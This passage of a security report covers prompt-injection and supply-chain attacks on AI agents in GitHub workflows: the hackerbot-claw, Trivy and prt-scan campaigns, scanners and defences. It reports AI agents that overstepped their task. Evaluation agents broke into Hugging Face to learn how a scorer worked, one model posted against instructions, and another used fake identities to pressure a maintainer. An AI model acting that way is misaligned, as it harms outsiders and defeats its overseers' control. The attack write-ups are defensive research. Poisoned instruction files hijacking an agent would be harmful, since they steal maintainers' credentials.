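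However, CI runners are easier for a stranger to reach, and a compromised release workflow can affect far more people than one compromised laptop. Attackers can also move between CI and developers' machines. In the Nx attack, a flaw in a workflow led to credentials being stolen from developers' machines, and some of those credentials could publish packages or change other repositories. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) describes an attack toolkit, released publicly in May 2026, that targets both CI pipelines and developers' workstations. Even if a project keeps its publishing token away from every agent in CI, an attacker may find another copy on a maintainer's computer.

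## Agents that attack repositories and packages

In most of the attacks described so far, someone misused an agent belonging to the project or one of its developers. Attackers can also direct their own agents at other people's repositories. An agent can also post to a repository or publish a harmful package without anyone telling it to attack.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began opening pull requests against well-known projects with flawed workflows. Its profile called it an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for cryptocurrency donations. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) lists seven targets. At six of them, the attacker tried to make the runner download and run a script from the same server, using whatever weakness that project's workflow had. At the seventh, the attacker tried to manipulate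 an AI reviewer.

| Target | Flaw in the workflow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a list of Go software | Ran a fork's code under `pull_request_target` | Code ran, and the attacker took a token with write access |
| Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner | Ran a fork's code under `pull_request_target` | Code ran, and Aqua lost control of the repository |
| Akri, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project | Let any user's comment start a script from a fork | Code ran |
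| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Pasted a branch name into shell code | Code probably ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | Pasted file names into shell code | Code probably ran; Datadog deployed fixes within nine hours |
| RustPython, a Python interpreter | Pasted a branch name into shell code | An injected command ran, but the script did not |
| Ambient Code's platform | Gave an AI reviewer the fork's CLAUDE.md | The reviewer refused the instructions |

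Sources disagree on how many of the attacks succeeded. Sharma writes that code ran at "at least 4 out of 7" targets, but elsewhere in the post he gives at least six and then five. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* reports five. Cohen's *Hackerbot-Claw* (2026) leaves out RustPython and counts three confirmed cases: awesome-go, Trivy and Akri.

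The total is uncertain mainly because two cases are only probable. Sharma infers that code ran at Microsoft and Datadog because the logs contain pauses of about two and a half minutes where there should have been almost none. Adding these two to the three confirmed cases gives five, and including RustPython's partial execution gives six. Sharma's figure of four would fit the three confirmed cases plus RustPython, but he doesn't explain how he counted.

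### An attempt to steer a Claude reviewer

Ambient Code's project used Claude to review pull requests. The workflow ran on `pull_request_target` and fetched the fork's files. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and its token could change code. The attacker replaced 109 lines of documentation in CLAUDE.md with instructions to alter the project's README file, push the change and post a comment approving the pull request. The workflow then loaded the altered CLAUDE.md as the project's own instructions.

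Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and opened its review with a warning about the file. The attacker then submitted a second pull request with instructions that looked like ordinary review guidelines. Claude refused those too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents.

Sharma's account describes two defences that held, although he calls Claude's detection the only one. The workflow also limited Claude to four commands, for viewing pull requests, listing issues and posting comments. Even if Claude had obeyed the instructions, it couldn't have edited the README or pushed anything, though it could have posted the false approval.

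The refusals differ from *GitInject*, where the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed harmful instructions in CLAUDE.md every time. The newer model may be more resistant, but this attacker also made the attack easy to recognise by telling Claude, in the first file, to add a note announcing a successful prompt injection. The *GitInject* file that misled the reviewer looked much more like a real project rule.

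Sharma adds that no official Anthropic example admits every GitHub user, but the company's example for sorting issues did, as Isbarov and colleagues found.

### How Aqua lost control of Trivy

Many organisations run Trivy in CI to check software for known vulnerabilities. One of Trivy's workflows ran code from forks on a runner that held a personal access token for aqua-bot, the automation account of Trivy's developer, Aqua. Proulx (2026) reports in *20 Days Later* that at least 33 workflows across Aqua's organisation used this token. The token probably gave access to many repositories, so a flaw in one project's workflow put the others at risk too.

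*Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (Robert) reproduces a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer compiled from GitHub's audit logs. The table combines this timeline with details from Sharma and Proulx. Times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February, 00:18 | An account called MegaGame10418 opens a pull request that triggers the flawed workflow |
| 27 February, 12:01 | Someone begins using the stolen token |
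| 28 February, 03:17 | hackerbot-claw opens and closes its own pull request |
| 28 February, 03:47 | Someone uses the stolen token to push a message in hackerbot-claw's name |
| 28 February, about 06:08 | Automated jobs that depend on the token start to fail |
| 1 March, 00:14 | A script deletes Trivy's releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1 |
| 1 March, 00:27 | The attacker renames the repository and puts an empty one in its place |

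Installation tools that downloaded Trivy from GitHub stopped working, as did pipelines that depended on them. Aqua restored the repository the same day, and the maintainers found no changes to the source code.

The attacker also published two malicious versions of Trivy's editor extension on Open VSX. As in the Nx attack, the malicious code used AI agents already on the developer's machine. It started up to five, including Claude, Codex and Gemini, with approval prompts disabled. In the first version, a prompt of about 2,000 words instructed the agents to collect credentials and send them out by any available route. In the second, the prompt instructed them to write their findings to a file and upload it to a repository under the victim's GitHub account.

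These versions were available for about 34 hours. Robert found no public repository with the name the second version would have used, and nobody has published the number of installations. It is therefore impossible to say whether the agents stole anything.

### Who stole the token

Sharma says hackerbot-claw stole the token on 28 February. But the audit logs show that someone used the token about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw opened its pull request, and the first malicious extension appeared on 27 February.

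BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* explains the theft better. The company recovered the script that MegaGame10418 used, which read secrets from the runner's memory and sent them to a web address. That address last received data about nine minutes after the attack began, which BoostSecurity thinks is probably when the attacker obtained the token.

Sources disagree on whether the same person controlled both accounts. Trivy's lead maintainer thought so because the accounts' country codes, client software and token records matched. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), a site run by Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz, rates the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy as false and names MegaGame10418 as the thief. It quotes Aqua's later post-mortem, which found that hackerbot-claw's client software and behaviour differed from those seen in the other activity.

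Even if two attackers were involved, hackerbot-claw probably had the token too. Proulx points out that aqua-bot created branches with the same unusual emoji name as hackerbot-claw's. According to the message pushed on 28 February, hackerbot-claw had found the leaked token and revoked it to protect the project. The failed jobs a few hours later could have resulted from that revocation, although Proulx attributes them to Aqua replacing the token. If either explanation is right, whoever deleted the releases the next night must have had another working credential.

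### Malicious releases in March

The theft did much more harm three weeks later. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the company replaced credentials after disclosing the first incident on 1 March, but the attacker kept access through some that still worked. On 19 March, the attacker used aqua-bot to release Trivy 0.69.4, which stole credentials from the machines that ran it.

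The attacker also altered two actions that other projects use to install and run Trivy. Workflows often refer to an action by a version tag, a label that anyone with write access can move to different code. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags on one action and all seven on the other. A project could therefore run the attacker's code without having changed its workflow. On GitHub's own runners, this code read secrets from memory and then ran the real scan, so the output looked normal.

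The malicious release of Trivy was available for a little over three hours, and the altered tags on the more widely used action were available for about 12 hours. Proulx reports that more than 10,000 workflows refer to that action, but does not report how many ran while the tags were altered.

An advisory reproduced in NixOS's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* suggests that Aqua's clean-up could have failed because Aqua didn't revoke all its credentials at once. Replacing them took a few days, and an attacker with one working token could have used it to read the new secrets. Microsoft (2026) also traces the March attack to access left over from the earlier incident, but Proulx, writing a day after the attack, considered it an open question how the attacker had regained access. Like Cline, Aqua announced that it had replaced its credentials while an attacker could still use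 at least one of them. The attacker returned again on 22 March, published malicious Docker images and made internal Aqua repositories public.

Wiz's *Tracking TeamPCP* reports that the attackers used secrets stolen through Trivy and later compromises to get into victims' cloud environments. McCarthy's site summarises a case investigated by Kudelski Security in which someone tested stolen Amazon keys and scanned 24 storage buckets. The intruder left no backdoor, but the victim wasn't logging access to the stored files, so it had no full record of what the intruder read.

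The malware's makers identified themselves in it as TeamPCP, a criminal group known for attacks on cloud systems. Aqua warns that the name could be a false flag but considers the attribution plausible because the methods and tools match the group's earlier attacks. StepSecurity, Sharma's company, attributes the February and March incidents to one attacker that began with hackerbot-claw. There is good evidence that the February theft led to the March releases, but much weaker evidence linking hackerbot-claw to those releases.

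### Whether hackerbot-claw was an AI agent

The only direct evidence that the account ran on Claude Opus 4.5 is its profile, which its owner could have filled in falsely. None of these reports on the campaign includes a record of the model's prompts or actions, or confirmation from Anthropic. BoostSecurity says the attacker used the agent OpenClaw but doesn't explain how it knows. Robinson calls the campaign autonomous in the security advisory *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026), while Cohen calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous".

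The account's own description of its method is also inconclusive. According to that description, the account searched for flaws with a list of nine classes and 47 sub-patterns, which an ordinary scanner could also use, then checked each flaw and tried to exploit it.

The attacks provide somewhat better evidence. Whoever ran the account found a suitable way into each workflow and corrected mistakes. At awesome-go, the first four attempts failed and the next two worked. At RustPython, the vulnerable step ran only if the project's formatting tool changed something. The first pull request didn't trigger a change, but a second one, opened within nine minutes, did.

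This is what an agent that reads error logs and tries again would do, but a skilled person could do the same. Cohen counts 14 pull requests in about 37 hours, and the six attempts at awesome-go took 18 hours, but that pace doesn't show whether an agent or a person was responsible either. A model probably did some of the work, but how much a person chose or corrected is unknown.

### The prt-scan campaign

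A much larger campaign, known as prt-scan, followed in March. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traces more than 500 malicious pull requests to one attacker, who used six accounts between 11 March and 3 April 2026. The last account opened its first malicious pull request two minutes after its creation and more than 475 over the next 26 hours. All of them targeted workflows that used `pull_request_target`.

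Wiz analysed more than 450 attempts, of which fewer than 10% succeeded. Most of the successful ones were against small hobby projects, where the attacker got only a token that expired with the job. But the attacker also stole some longer-lasting cloud credentials and published malicious versions of two npm packages that shared a maintainer. Better-known targets, including Sentry and NixOS, blocked the attack by requiring approval for first-time contributors or by limiting who could start the workflow and which files would trigger it.

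The attacker's early pull requests mostly contained crude shell scripts. By April, the attacker was placing the malicious code in a file that suited each project, such as a test file for a Go program or a build script for a JavaScript one. Wiz considers this tailoring, along with the speed, a sign that a language model wrote the code.

The attacker also made mistakes that an expert would probably have avoided. They sent one Python project a Rust build file. The malicious code tried to create new workflows with tokens that usually lacked permission to do so. It also tried to bypass a label requirement by adding the label itself, which such tokens rarely have permission to do. Wiz concludes that the attacker had automation but little understanding of GitHub's rules.

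### What AI added to the attacks

All the flaws that hackerbot-claw used to run code were well known. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher quoted by InfoQ, compares them to older attacks on databases and websites in which a program trusts outside input. Attackers don't need a language model to find such flaws. BoostSecurity's scanner, which checks workflows against fixed rules, flagged the vulnerable Trivy workflow in November 2025, three months before anyone exploited it.

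Attackers don't need a model to work fast or at scale. An ordinary script could have posted the texts in the September 2026 issue-injection campaign, and it could easily have matched the last prt-scan account's average of about 18 pull requests an hour.

An agent probably helps an attacker most by adapting the attack to each project. A fixed script can submit the same change to hundreds of projects, but the change does nothing unless the project runs the altered file. Someone has to read each workflow and find a file it will execute. In prt-scan, a model seems to have done this for hundreds of projects, though often badly. Wiz argues that AI lets people with little skill run attacks that used to require expertise, and prt-scan's mix of tailored code and elementary mistakes supports this.

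It is less clear how much the tailoring improved the attacker's chances, because Wiz doesn't give separate success rates for the crude and tailored attacks, and the later waves also hit different projects. Fewer than 10% of about 500 attempts succeeded, so Wiz's estimate of "dozens of successful compromises" is possible, but the total is below 50 and most were minor.

The Trivy case did the most damage, but it is weak evidence of what AI adds to an attack. MegaGame10418 used a known script for reading a runner's memory, and nothing in BoostSecurity's account suggests that a model chose the target or wrote the attack. The March releases depended on a stolen credential and an incomplete clean-up. The clearest use of AI against Trivy's users was in the editor extension, and it involved the victims' own agents.

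### Agents that overstepped their task

In several cases from July 2026, an agent affected people outside its task although nobody had directed it to attack them. In the largest, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

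In a smaller case, OpenAI reported in July that one of its models had posted publicly on GitHub against its instructions. Withholding the credential a model needs to post is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to, and the same applies to a triage agent that has more permissions than it needs.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Mythos 5 had made a malicious package for PyPI, the public registry for Python software, during a misconfigured test. The package ran on 15 systems. The main failure was the mistake in the test's setup, which allowed the code to affect systems outside the test. The model's willingness to write harmful code matters less here, because a test of offensive skills can call for it. The owners of the affected systems faced the same problem as victims of a deliberate attack.

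In test runs that July, the UK's AI Security Institute saw an agent use fake identities to press a maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. Fake supporters could make a change look more widely wanted or better reviewed than it is, much like the false claims of earlier approval that misled AI reviewers in SEVRA-BENCH. One refusal isn't enough to show how often maintainers would resist such pressure, especially if they had little time to read the code themselves.

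## How many workflows are exposed and how they get fixed

Two research groups have searched public repositories for workflows that an outsider could exploit through an AI model. Wang and colleagues used their scanner, TaintAWI, to trace the flow of text through workflow files, while Fendley and colleagues ran workflows and attacked them with JAW. Both groups found flaws in about 3.7% of the workflows they examined, but the match is largely a coincidence because they searched different collections and counted different things.

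### How TaintAWI traces an outsider's text

TaintAWI uses taint analysis, a long-established method for finding injection flaws. Without running the workflow, it marks every value an outsider can control as tainted, follows the value wherever the workflow copies it, and reports a flaw if the value reaches a place where it could do harm.

TaintAWI first needs a record of each AI-assisted action: which inputs go into a prompt, which outputs contain the model's answer, whether the model can use tools, and which settings limit who may call it. Wang and colleagues used a language model to build these records from the files and documentation of 1,033 actions. They checked 100 of the records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. They also reviewed the most widely used actions in full.

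TaintAWI then turns each workflow into a graph and applies five rules to it. The graph's nodes are values and steps, and its arrows show where data can flow. In the table, u, v and w are nodes, τ(u) = ⊤ means that u is tainted, and u ⇝ v means that data can flow from u to v. A is one use of an AI-assisted action, Src is the set of fields an outsider controls, and Snk is the set of later operations that can change something, such as a command that edits an issue or pushes code.

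| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u ∈ Src → τ(u) = ⊤ | A field that an outsider controls is tainted |
| 2 | τ(u) = ⊤, u ⇝ v → τ(v) = ⊤ | Anything that receives tainted data is tainted |
| 3 | τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), A ∈ Agentic → prompt-to-agent | Tainted text in the prompt of an agent with tools is a flaw |
| 4 | τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), v ∈ Output(A) → τ(v) = ⊤ | If the prompt is tainted, so is the model's answer |
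| 5 | τ(v) = ⊤, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w, w ∈ Snk → prompt-to-script | A tainted answer that reaches a sensitive later step is a flaw |

In GitHub's old issue-summary template, for example, rules 1 and 2 taint the prompt, rule 4 taints the summary, and rule 5 reports the command that posts it. Rule 4 is deliberately cautious, as it taints the model's output even though the model may have ignored the outsider's text. Without this rule, TaintAWI would have found only 103 of the 496 flaws the researchers confirmed, and none of the prompt-to-script ones.

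Finally, TaintAWI discards any path that an access check stops outsiders from triggering. The check can be built into the action or written into the workflow as a condition. A setting that admits everyone doesn't count as a check, and neither does a warning in the prompt.

### What the scan found

Wang and colleagues scanned 13,392 public workflows from 10,792 repositories. In 881 workflows, an outsider's text had a path to a prompt or a later step, but an effective access check blocked that path in 362 of them (41.1%). TaintAWI reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed every report and judged 496 to be exploitable and 23 to be false alarms, a precision of 95.6%. Other people had already reported 153 of the exploitable flaws, which remained unfixed, and the other 343 were previously unknown.

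The confirmed flaws include 419 prompt-to-script cases (84.5%) and 103 prompt-to-agent cases (20.8%), with 26 workflows in both groups. In 86.5% of cases, an outsider's text could enter through the title or body of an issue. GitHub's AI Inference action was involved in 393 cases (79.2%).

The risk varies greatly between actions. The last column of this table shows each action's confirmed flaws divided by the number of workflows Wang and colleagues found using it.

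| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |
| Google's Gemini CLI action | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| Anthropic's base action for Claude Code | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| OpenAI's Codex action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic's main Claude Code action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The overall figure of 3.7% is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular workflow is unsafe, because it combines an action that was unsafe in about half of the workflows using it with one that was unsafe in about one in 400.

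"Exploitable" also covers a wide range of harm. The researchers confirmed the flaws by reviewing the workflows and didn't require an attack that could steal a credential. A workflow counts as exploitable even if an outsider can only choose the labels on an issue. In 78.8% of cases, the workflow could change something through GitHub, for example by labelling or editing an issue, and 61.9% involved a shell command or other tool. The two groups overlap.

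### What the scanner can miss

TaintAWI detects outsiders' text only when the workflow itself passes it to the model. It doesn't report workflows that pass only an issue's number and leave the agent to fetch the text. Wang and colleagues recommend this design as safer if the agent fetches the text with restricted commands. But Daelman had found that agents that fetch issues themselves could also leak their token, so a workflow that TaintAWI doesn't report may still be unsafe. This gap may also partly explain the low figure for Anthropic's main action.

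Wang and colleagues compared TaintAWI with four other scanners. Two of them look for prompt injection in workflows, and the other two, Argus and GitHub's CodeQL, are general taint-analysis tools. Each of these four raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts but found only 66 to 78 of the 496 confirmed flaws.

This comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 flaws came from its own reports. TaintAWI was bound to score 100%, and the comparison left out any flaw that another tool found but TaintAWI missed. Most of the 496 are also prompt-to-script flaws, which none of the other tools can trace past the prompt. The other tools found between 64% and 76% of the 103 prompt-to-agent flaws.

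To estimate how many flaws TaintAWI had missed, the researchers examined 400 alerts that only rival tools had raised and found 13 real flaws. The rival tools raised about 5,760 alerts outside the confirmed set. If the same proportion were real, about 190 of those alerts would point to flaws that TaintAWI missed, although several alerts could concern the same workflow. This estimate excludes flaws that no tool reported. The count of 496 is therefore probably too low even for this collection.

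### How JAW counted

Fendley and colleagues collected 112,568 GitHub workflows from 55,684 repositories that had at least one commit in the year before March 2026. JAW hijacked 4,174 of these workflows. The researchers also tested 9,154 public templates for n8n, a platform that connects business software, and hijacked eight.

Before attacking a workflow in a private copy, JAW checks whether an outsider's action can cause the agent to run. Running and tracing a workflow took eight minutes on average and cost 62 cents in model fees, and most of the attacks that followed finished within an hour. This approach is much slower than reading files, which let TaintAWI scan its whole collection in about 12 minutes.

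| | TaintAWI | JAW |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows examined | 13,392 that call a listed AI-assisted action | 112,568 from active repositories, whether or not they use AI |
| Workflows with a flaw | 496 (3.7%) | 4,174 (3.7%) |
| Evidence required | A path for the outsider's text, confirmed by reviewing the workflow | An attack that achieves its goal in a private copy |
| Models without tools | Included if a later step acts on the answer | Not included, because the attack needs a tool call |
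| Runs that a maintainer must start | Excluded | Included |

The two scans probably found largely different workflows. Most of TaintAWI's cases involve AI Inference, which normally gives the model no tools, while JAW's attacks have to make an agent use its tools. JAW also found 4,174 hijackable agents, about 40 times TaintAWI's 103 prompt-to-agent cases. Part of the difference may come from JAW's larger collection and its inclusion of workflows that a maintainer starts on an outsider's text. Fendley and colleagues don't break down the 4,174 by trigger, so it is unclear how many an outsider could exploit without a maintainer's involvement.

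Neither percentage is the share of all agentic workflows that are vulnerable. JAW's total includes workflows with no agent, and Fendley and colleagues don't report how many there were. For example, if one in ten workflows in the collection used an agent, JAW would have hijacked 37% of the agentic ones.

TaintAWI's total leaves out forks, as well as workflows that run an agent's command-line program without using a listed action. But it includes workflows that call a model without tools, and perhaps some whose action doesn't use a model at all.

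Both collections are also becoming outdated. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found nearly six times as many files referring to Anthropic's Claude Code action as TaintAWI's collection contained. The two groups searched differently, so growth doesn't account for all of the difference.

JAW's successful attacks are stronger evidence than a path in a graph, but they don't prove that every original repository was exposed. The attacks were tested on private copies, which contain a project's files but not all of its GitHub settings. For example, a setting that requires approval before running workflows for outside contributors might have stopped some of these attacks.

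### Copied templates and shared actions

A mistake in an official template can appear in many projects. The 93 uncorrected copies of GitHub's summary template made up 18% of TaintAWI's reports.

Wang and colleagues found that Google's example for sorting issues had also spread to more than 100 workflows, but they confirmed only 31 flaws in workflows using Google's action. They don't explain the difference. Some projects may have added an access check or changed the part that caused the problem, so the larger figure is better evidence of how far the example spread than of how many projects an outsider could attack. After correcting the example, Google revised its security guidelines to cover access checks.

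Flaws in a shared action are easier to fix centrally. The workflows JAW hijacked relied on only 15 widely used actions, so fixing a few actions could protect many projects. Fendley and colleagues therefore reported problems to the actions' maintainers and, where applicable, to the owners of the affected workflows, and gave them 45 days before publishing. By the time of the paper, they had received seven acknowledgements and seven full or partial fixes.

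### What happened to the reports

Of the 343 previously unknown flaws, Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 in repositories that had GitHub stars or a record of a successful workflow run. The other 156 were apparently in repositories with neither, so nearly half of the new flaws may be in projects that hardly anyone uses or in workflows that have never worked.

For 102 repositories among the 187 priority cases, the researchers found no private channel for security reports. Describing the flaw in a public issue would have told attackers about it too, so the researchers first asked the maintainers to set up a private channel or publish a security policy.

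They formally reported the other 85 cases and received 26 responses. Maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the flaws, 21 of which were listed as fixed. The other two responses, from OpenAI and Google, were listed as acknowledgements, although Google changed its example. Eleven of the 26 responses concerned repositories with fewer than ten stars.

The 24 accepted or fixed cases are 28% of those formally reported but only 7% of the newly discovered flaws. These figures date from the time of the paper, and some maintainers may have fixed a workflow without replying. But few of the copied templates had a confirmed fix by then. TaintAWI had found 93 old copies of GitHub's `summary.yml` template, while only seven of the 24 cases were in files with that name.

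### Bounties without public warnings

Agent vendors have security teams and pay for vulnerability reports, but their users may still not learn about a flaw. Guan's Comment and Control attacks made agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub leak credentials. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reports that Anthropic paid him and his colleagues a bounty of $100, Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. When she wrote in April 2026, none of the companies had published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, a public identification number for a vulnerability.

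This matters most to projects that pin an action to an exact version. Pinning protects them if an attacker moves a version tag to malicious code, as happened to Trivy's actions. But a pinned workflow keeps running an old version until someone updates it. An advisory gives the maintainer a reason to update, and security tools can use it to find affected projects. Guan told Lyons he was certain that some users had pinned vulnerable versions and might never learn of the risk, but he didn't say how many. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* raises the same concern about users of older versions.

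None of the vendors answered Lyons's questions, so their reasons for not publishing advisories can only be inferred. Anthropic recommends in its documentation that projects use its security-review action only on trusted pull requests and require approval before workflows run for any external contributor. Running the action on a stranger's pull request therefore goes against Anthropic's guidance. GitHub called Guan's finding a "previously identified architectural limitation", according to Techzine. These reports include no comparable explanation from Google.

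A commentary on ThreatCluster criticises AI companies for describing such flaws as "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk" and then only updating their documentation. It concedes that vendors can't really fix prompt injection. That may explain why there is no complete fix, but it is a weak reason not to warn users. A maintainer who knows about an unfixed flaw can still remove a secret or require approval for each run. Anthropic had also blocked the command Guan used, so users had an update to install.

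Prompt injection in a workflow can qualify for a CVE. Two of the projects that responded to Wang and colleagues, nnU-Net and XTuner, have CVE numbers for flaws in their Claude workflows, and seven more cases were awaiting CVE numbers.

The vendors were more open about some of the flaws Meged presented in August 2026. Anthropic assigned a CVE to one, as Underhill reports, and Google published an advisory for another. In both cases, the software had failed to enforce a restriction. That kind of flaw fits the usual form of an advisory better than a model following the wrong person's instructions does.

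Meged thinks vendors are right to pay bounties and says Anthropic treated his team well. But he told Help Net Security that paying for each bypass separately can make a problem look closed when the underlying weakness remains. He prefers Google's name for its change, "Update to the Trust Model", because it describes a design problem.

### Vendor defaults and maintainers' choices

The disagreement over advisories is part of a larger dispute about who should prevent these attacks. Vendors can point out that maintainers choose the workflow's trigger, permissions and secrets, and can switch off a default access check. TaintAWI found 27 exploitable workflows using the main Claude Code action or the Codex action, and in most of them the maintainer had presumably set that check to allow outsiders.

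Wang and colleagues argue that relying on maintainers is fragile, and their data support this. Of the 881 workflows with a tainted path, 335 had an effective check built into the action, but only 56 had one that the maintainer wrote into the workflow. Both counts include 29 workflows that had both kinds. Few AI-assisted actions have a built-in check, so maintainers who use the others have to write their own.

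Confirmed flaws appeared in 0.2% of the workflows using Anthropic's main action, which has a built-in check, and in 8.8% of those using its base action, which has none. The check may not account for the whole difference, because maintainers may use the base action for different jobs and TaintAWI may miss more flaws in workflows that use the main one. But the gap is large enough that a safe default looks worthwhile.

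Following a vendor's advice doesn't always protect a maintainer either. Meged's attacks worked against the vendors' default configurations and, for Gemini CLI, against Google's recommended security settings. Likewise, the maintainers who copied GitHub's summary template got the unsafe command from it.

Vendors therefore have to fix some flaws, such as a tool restriction that their software ignores, and maintainers have to fix others, such as a workflow's access to a secret it doesn't need. Meged found similar weaknesses in all three vendors' products, where one part of the software accepted another part's safety decision without checking it again. He thinks the companies need to work on this together, but he leaves open whether that requires a formal standard.

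A default access check isn't enough to secure workflows that are meant to serve strangers, such as GitHub's summary template. Wang and colleagues suggest that actions also limit the form of the model's answer where possible. But a summary has to be free text, so whoever writes the next step must still handle it safely.

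## What each defence blocks and what it costs

Maintainers can protect an agentic workflow by changing its settings, approving each run themselves, or moving the agent to a system where it can't change anything directly. Most of these defences also take away something the project wanted from the agent.

### Workflow settings against nine attacks

Isbarov and colleagues measured which attacks several settings block and how much those settings interfere with ordinary reviews. They used nine of GitInject's eleven attacks, leaving out the two that arrive through issues because the settings affect only pull requests. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests and spotting outdated documentation. They ran every attack and task five times under each configuration.

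| Configuration | Attacks that still succeeded, of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 | 5 |
| Checkout doesn't save its token | 6 | 5 |
| Restricted tools | 5 | 4 |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 3 | 4 |
| All three settings above | 2 | 4 |
| Author filter | 0 | 4 |
| All three settings plus the author filter | 0 | 3 |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 | 4 |

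The option `persist-credentials: false` stops the checkout step from saving its token in git's settings, which blocked the three attacks that relied on that token. The four attacks on the reviewer's judgment still worked, as did denial of wallet and the theft of the Gemini key, which is in the harness's process, not git's settings. This was the only setting that broke none of the five tasks, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout action, with or without an AI agent. But all five were review tasks, so the test probably couldn't detect the problems it causes for workflows whose later steps need the saved token to push code.

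Restricting the tools means giving the agent a short list of permitted commands instead of a general shell. This stopped all four credential thefts, including that of the Gemini key, because the agent could no longer run the command that inspected its parent process. It didn't stop the attacks on the reviewer's judgment, which need no commands, or denial of wallet, since the model still has to read the text and answer. The one task the agent could no longer complete needed the shell. Isbarov and colleagues caution that they blocked only the commands their attacks used, and that an agent might still leave a malicious file for a later step to run. The restriction also has to work as written, which it didn't in earlier versions of Gemini CLI.

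Removing Markdown files from the runner's copy before the agent starts prevents it from loading a CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md from the fork. This blocked all six instruction-file attacks. The two attacks through the pull request's description remained, as did denial of wallet. With the files gone, the agent can't review changes to the documentation or read the project's own instructions. Restoring the instruction files from the base branch would avoid most of that loss, but Isbarov and colleagues didn't test it. They warn against relying on a path filter, which starts a workflow only when certain files change, because an attacker can get past it by changing an ordinary source file in the same pull request.

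With all three settings in place, two attacks still worked: denial of wallet and the fake audit notice in a pull request's description, which persuades the reviewer to overlook a flaw. Neither uses a saved token, a shell or an instruction file. Six of the nine models resisted the audit notice, so a project using one of them might remain vulnerable only to denial of wallet, at least against these fixed texts. With the three settings combined, the agent completed one fewer task. Restricting tools or removing Markdown files alone had the same effect, so those two settings probably prevent the same task. Isbarov and colleagues recommend this combination as the baseline for a project that wants automatic reviews of outside contributions.

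Advisory-only permissions let the agent comment on a pull request but not merge it. All nine attacks still counted as successful, because the agent leaked the credential, missed the flaw or ran up the bill. This score understates the setting's value, since the test didn't measure whether harmful code was merged. With advisory-only permissions, a person must decide whether to merge, although a deceived agent may not have warned them.

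### Why the author filter stopped every attack

An author filter lets the agent run only on pull requests from trusted accounts. All nine attacks that Isbarov and colleagues tested came from accounts outside the trusted list, so the agent never started and none of the attacks succeeded. They acknowledge that this result comes from their choice of attacks. If an attacker had got a harmful instruction file merged before the maintainers added the filter, the agent would load it while reviewing a pull request from a trusted account. An attacker who had taken over a trusted account would also pass the filter.

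The loss of usefulness likewise depends on the choice of tasks. The filter refuses automatic review to every outsider, so the four of five tasks that the agent completed must have come from accounts the filter admits. A volunteer project that gets most of its pull requests from strangers could lose most of its automatic reviews, while a company whose employees write nearly all its code would lose few.

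In the table, combining the filter with the other three settings blocks no more attacks than the filter alone and completes one task fewer. The other settings would still limit what an attacker could do after getting past the filter, but the suite has no attack that gets past it, so the table doesn't show this benefit.

The results come from only nine chosen attacks, so they are better evidence of how each setting works than of how often it would protect a real project. They also don't cover triage agents triggered by issues, like the one Cline used.

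### Approving each run

An author filter blocks all outsiders, whereas an approval requirement lets a maintainer decide case by case. The approval requirement prevents harm only from runs the maintainer refuses, since an approved run is as exposed as any other.

Isbarov and colleagues therefore treat approval as a different way of running the service and don't score it in their comparison. A project that requires approval gives up automatic review, and its contributors have to wait for a maintainer.

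Approval probably works best against crude mass attacks. In the prt-scan campaign, some well-known projects were safe because they required approval for first-time contributors, and a maintainer could easily see that the pull requests were suspicious. Approval is less reliable when the harmful text is hidden or looks like a normal request. A rule that covers only first-time contributors also gives attackers a reason to make a small, harmless contribution first.

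### Separating reading from writing

Another approach lets the agent run automatically but gives it no power to change anything. The agent reads the issue and proposes an action, and a separate job checks the proposal and carries it out. GitHub Agentic Workflows uses this design.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains the problem the design addresses. By default, an ordinary workflow runs everything in a single trust domain, so no component is protected from the others. An agent there can interfere with the MCP servers that supply its tools, read authentication secrets and contact any server on the internet.

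Suppose a maintainer uses GitHub Agentic Workflows to sort new issues. According to GitHub's documentation, a run has five main stages:

1. The workflow checks the role and permissions of whoever triggered it, and sanitises the incoming text.
2. The agent starts in an isolated container with read-only permissions. A firewall limits which servers it can contact, and a proxy outside the container holds the credentials it needs.
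3. The agent reads the issue and writes its proposal in a fixed format, for example a request to add a certain label.
4. A second job scans the proposal for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code.
5. If the scan finds nothing suspicious, a job with write permission performs the action, provided the workflow file allows it.

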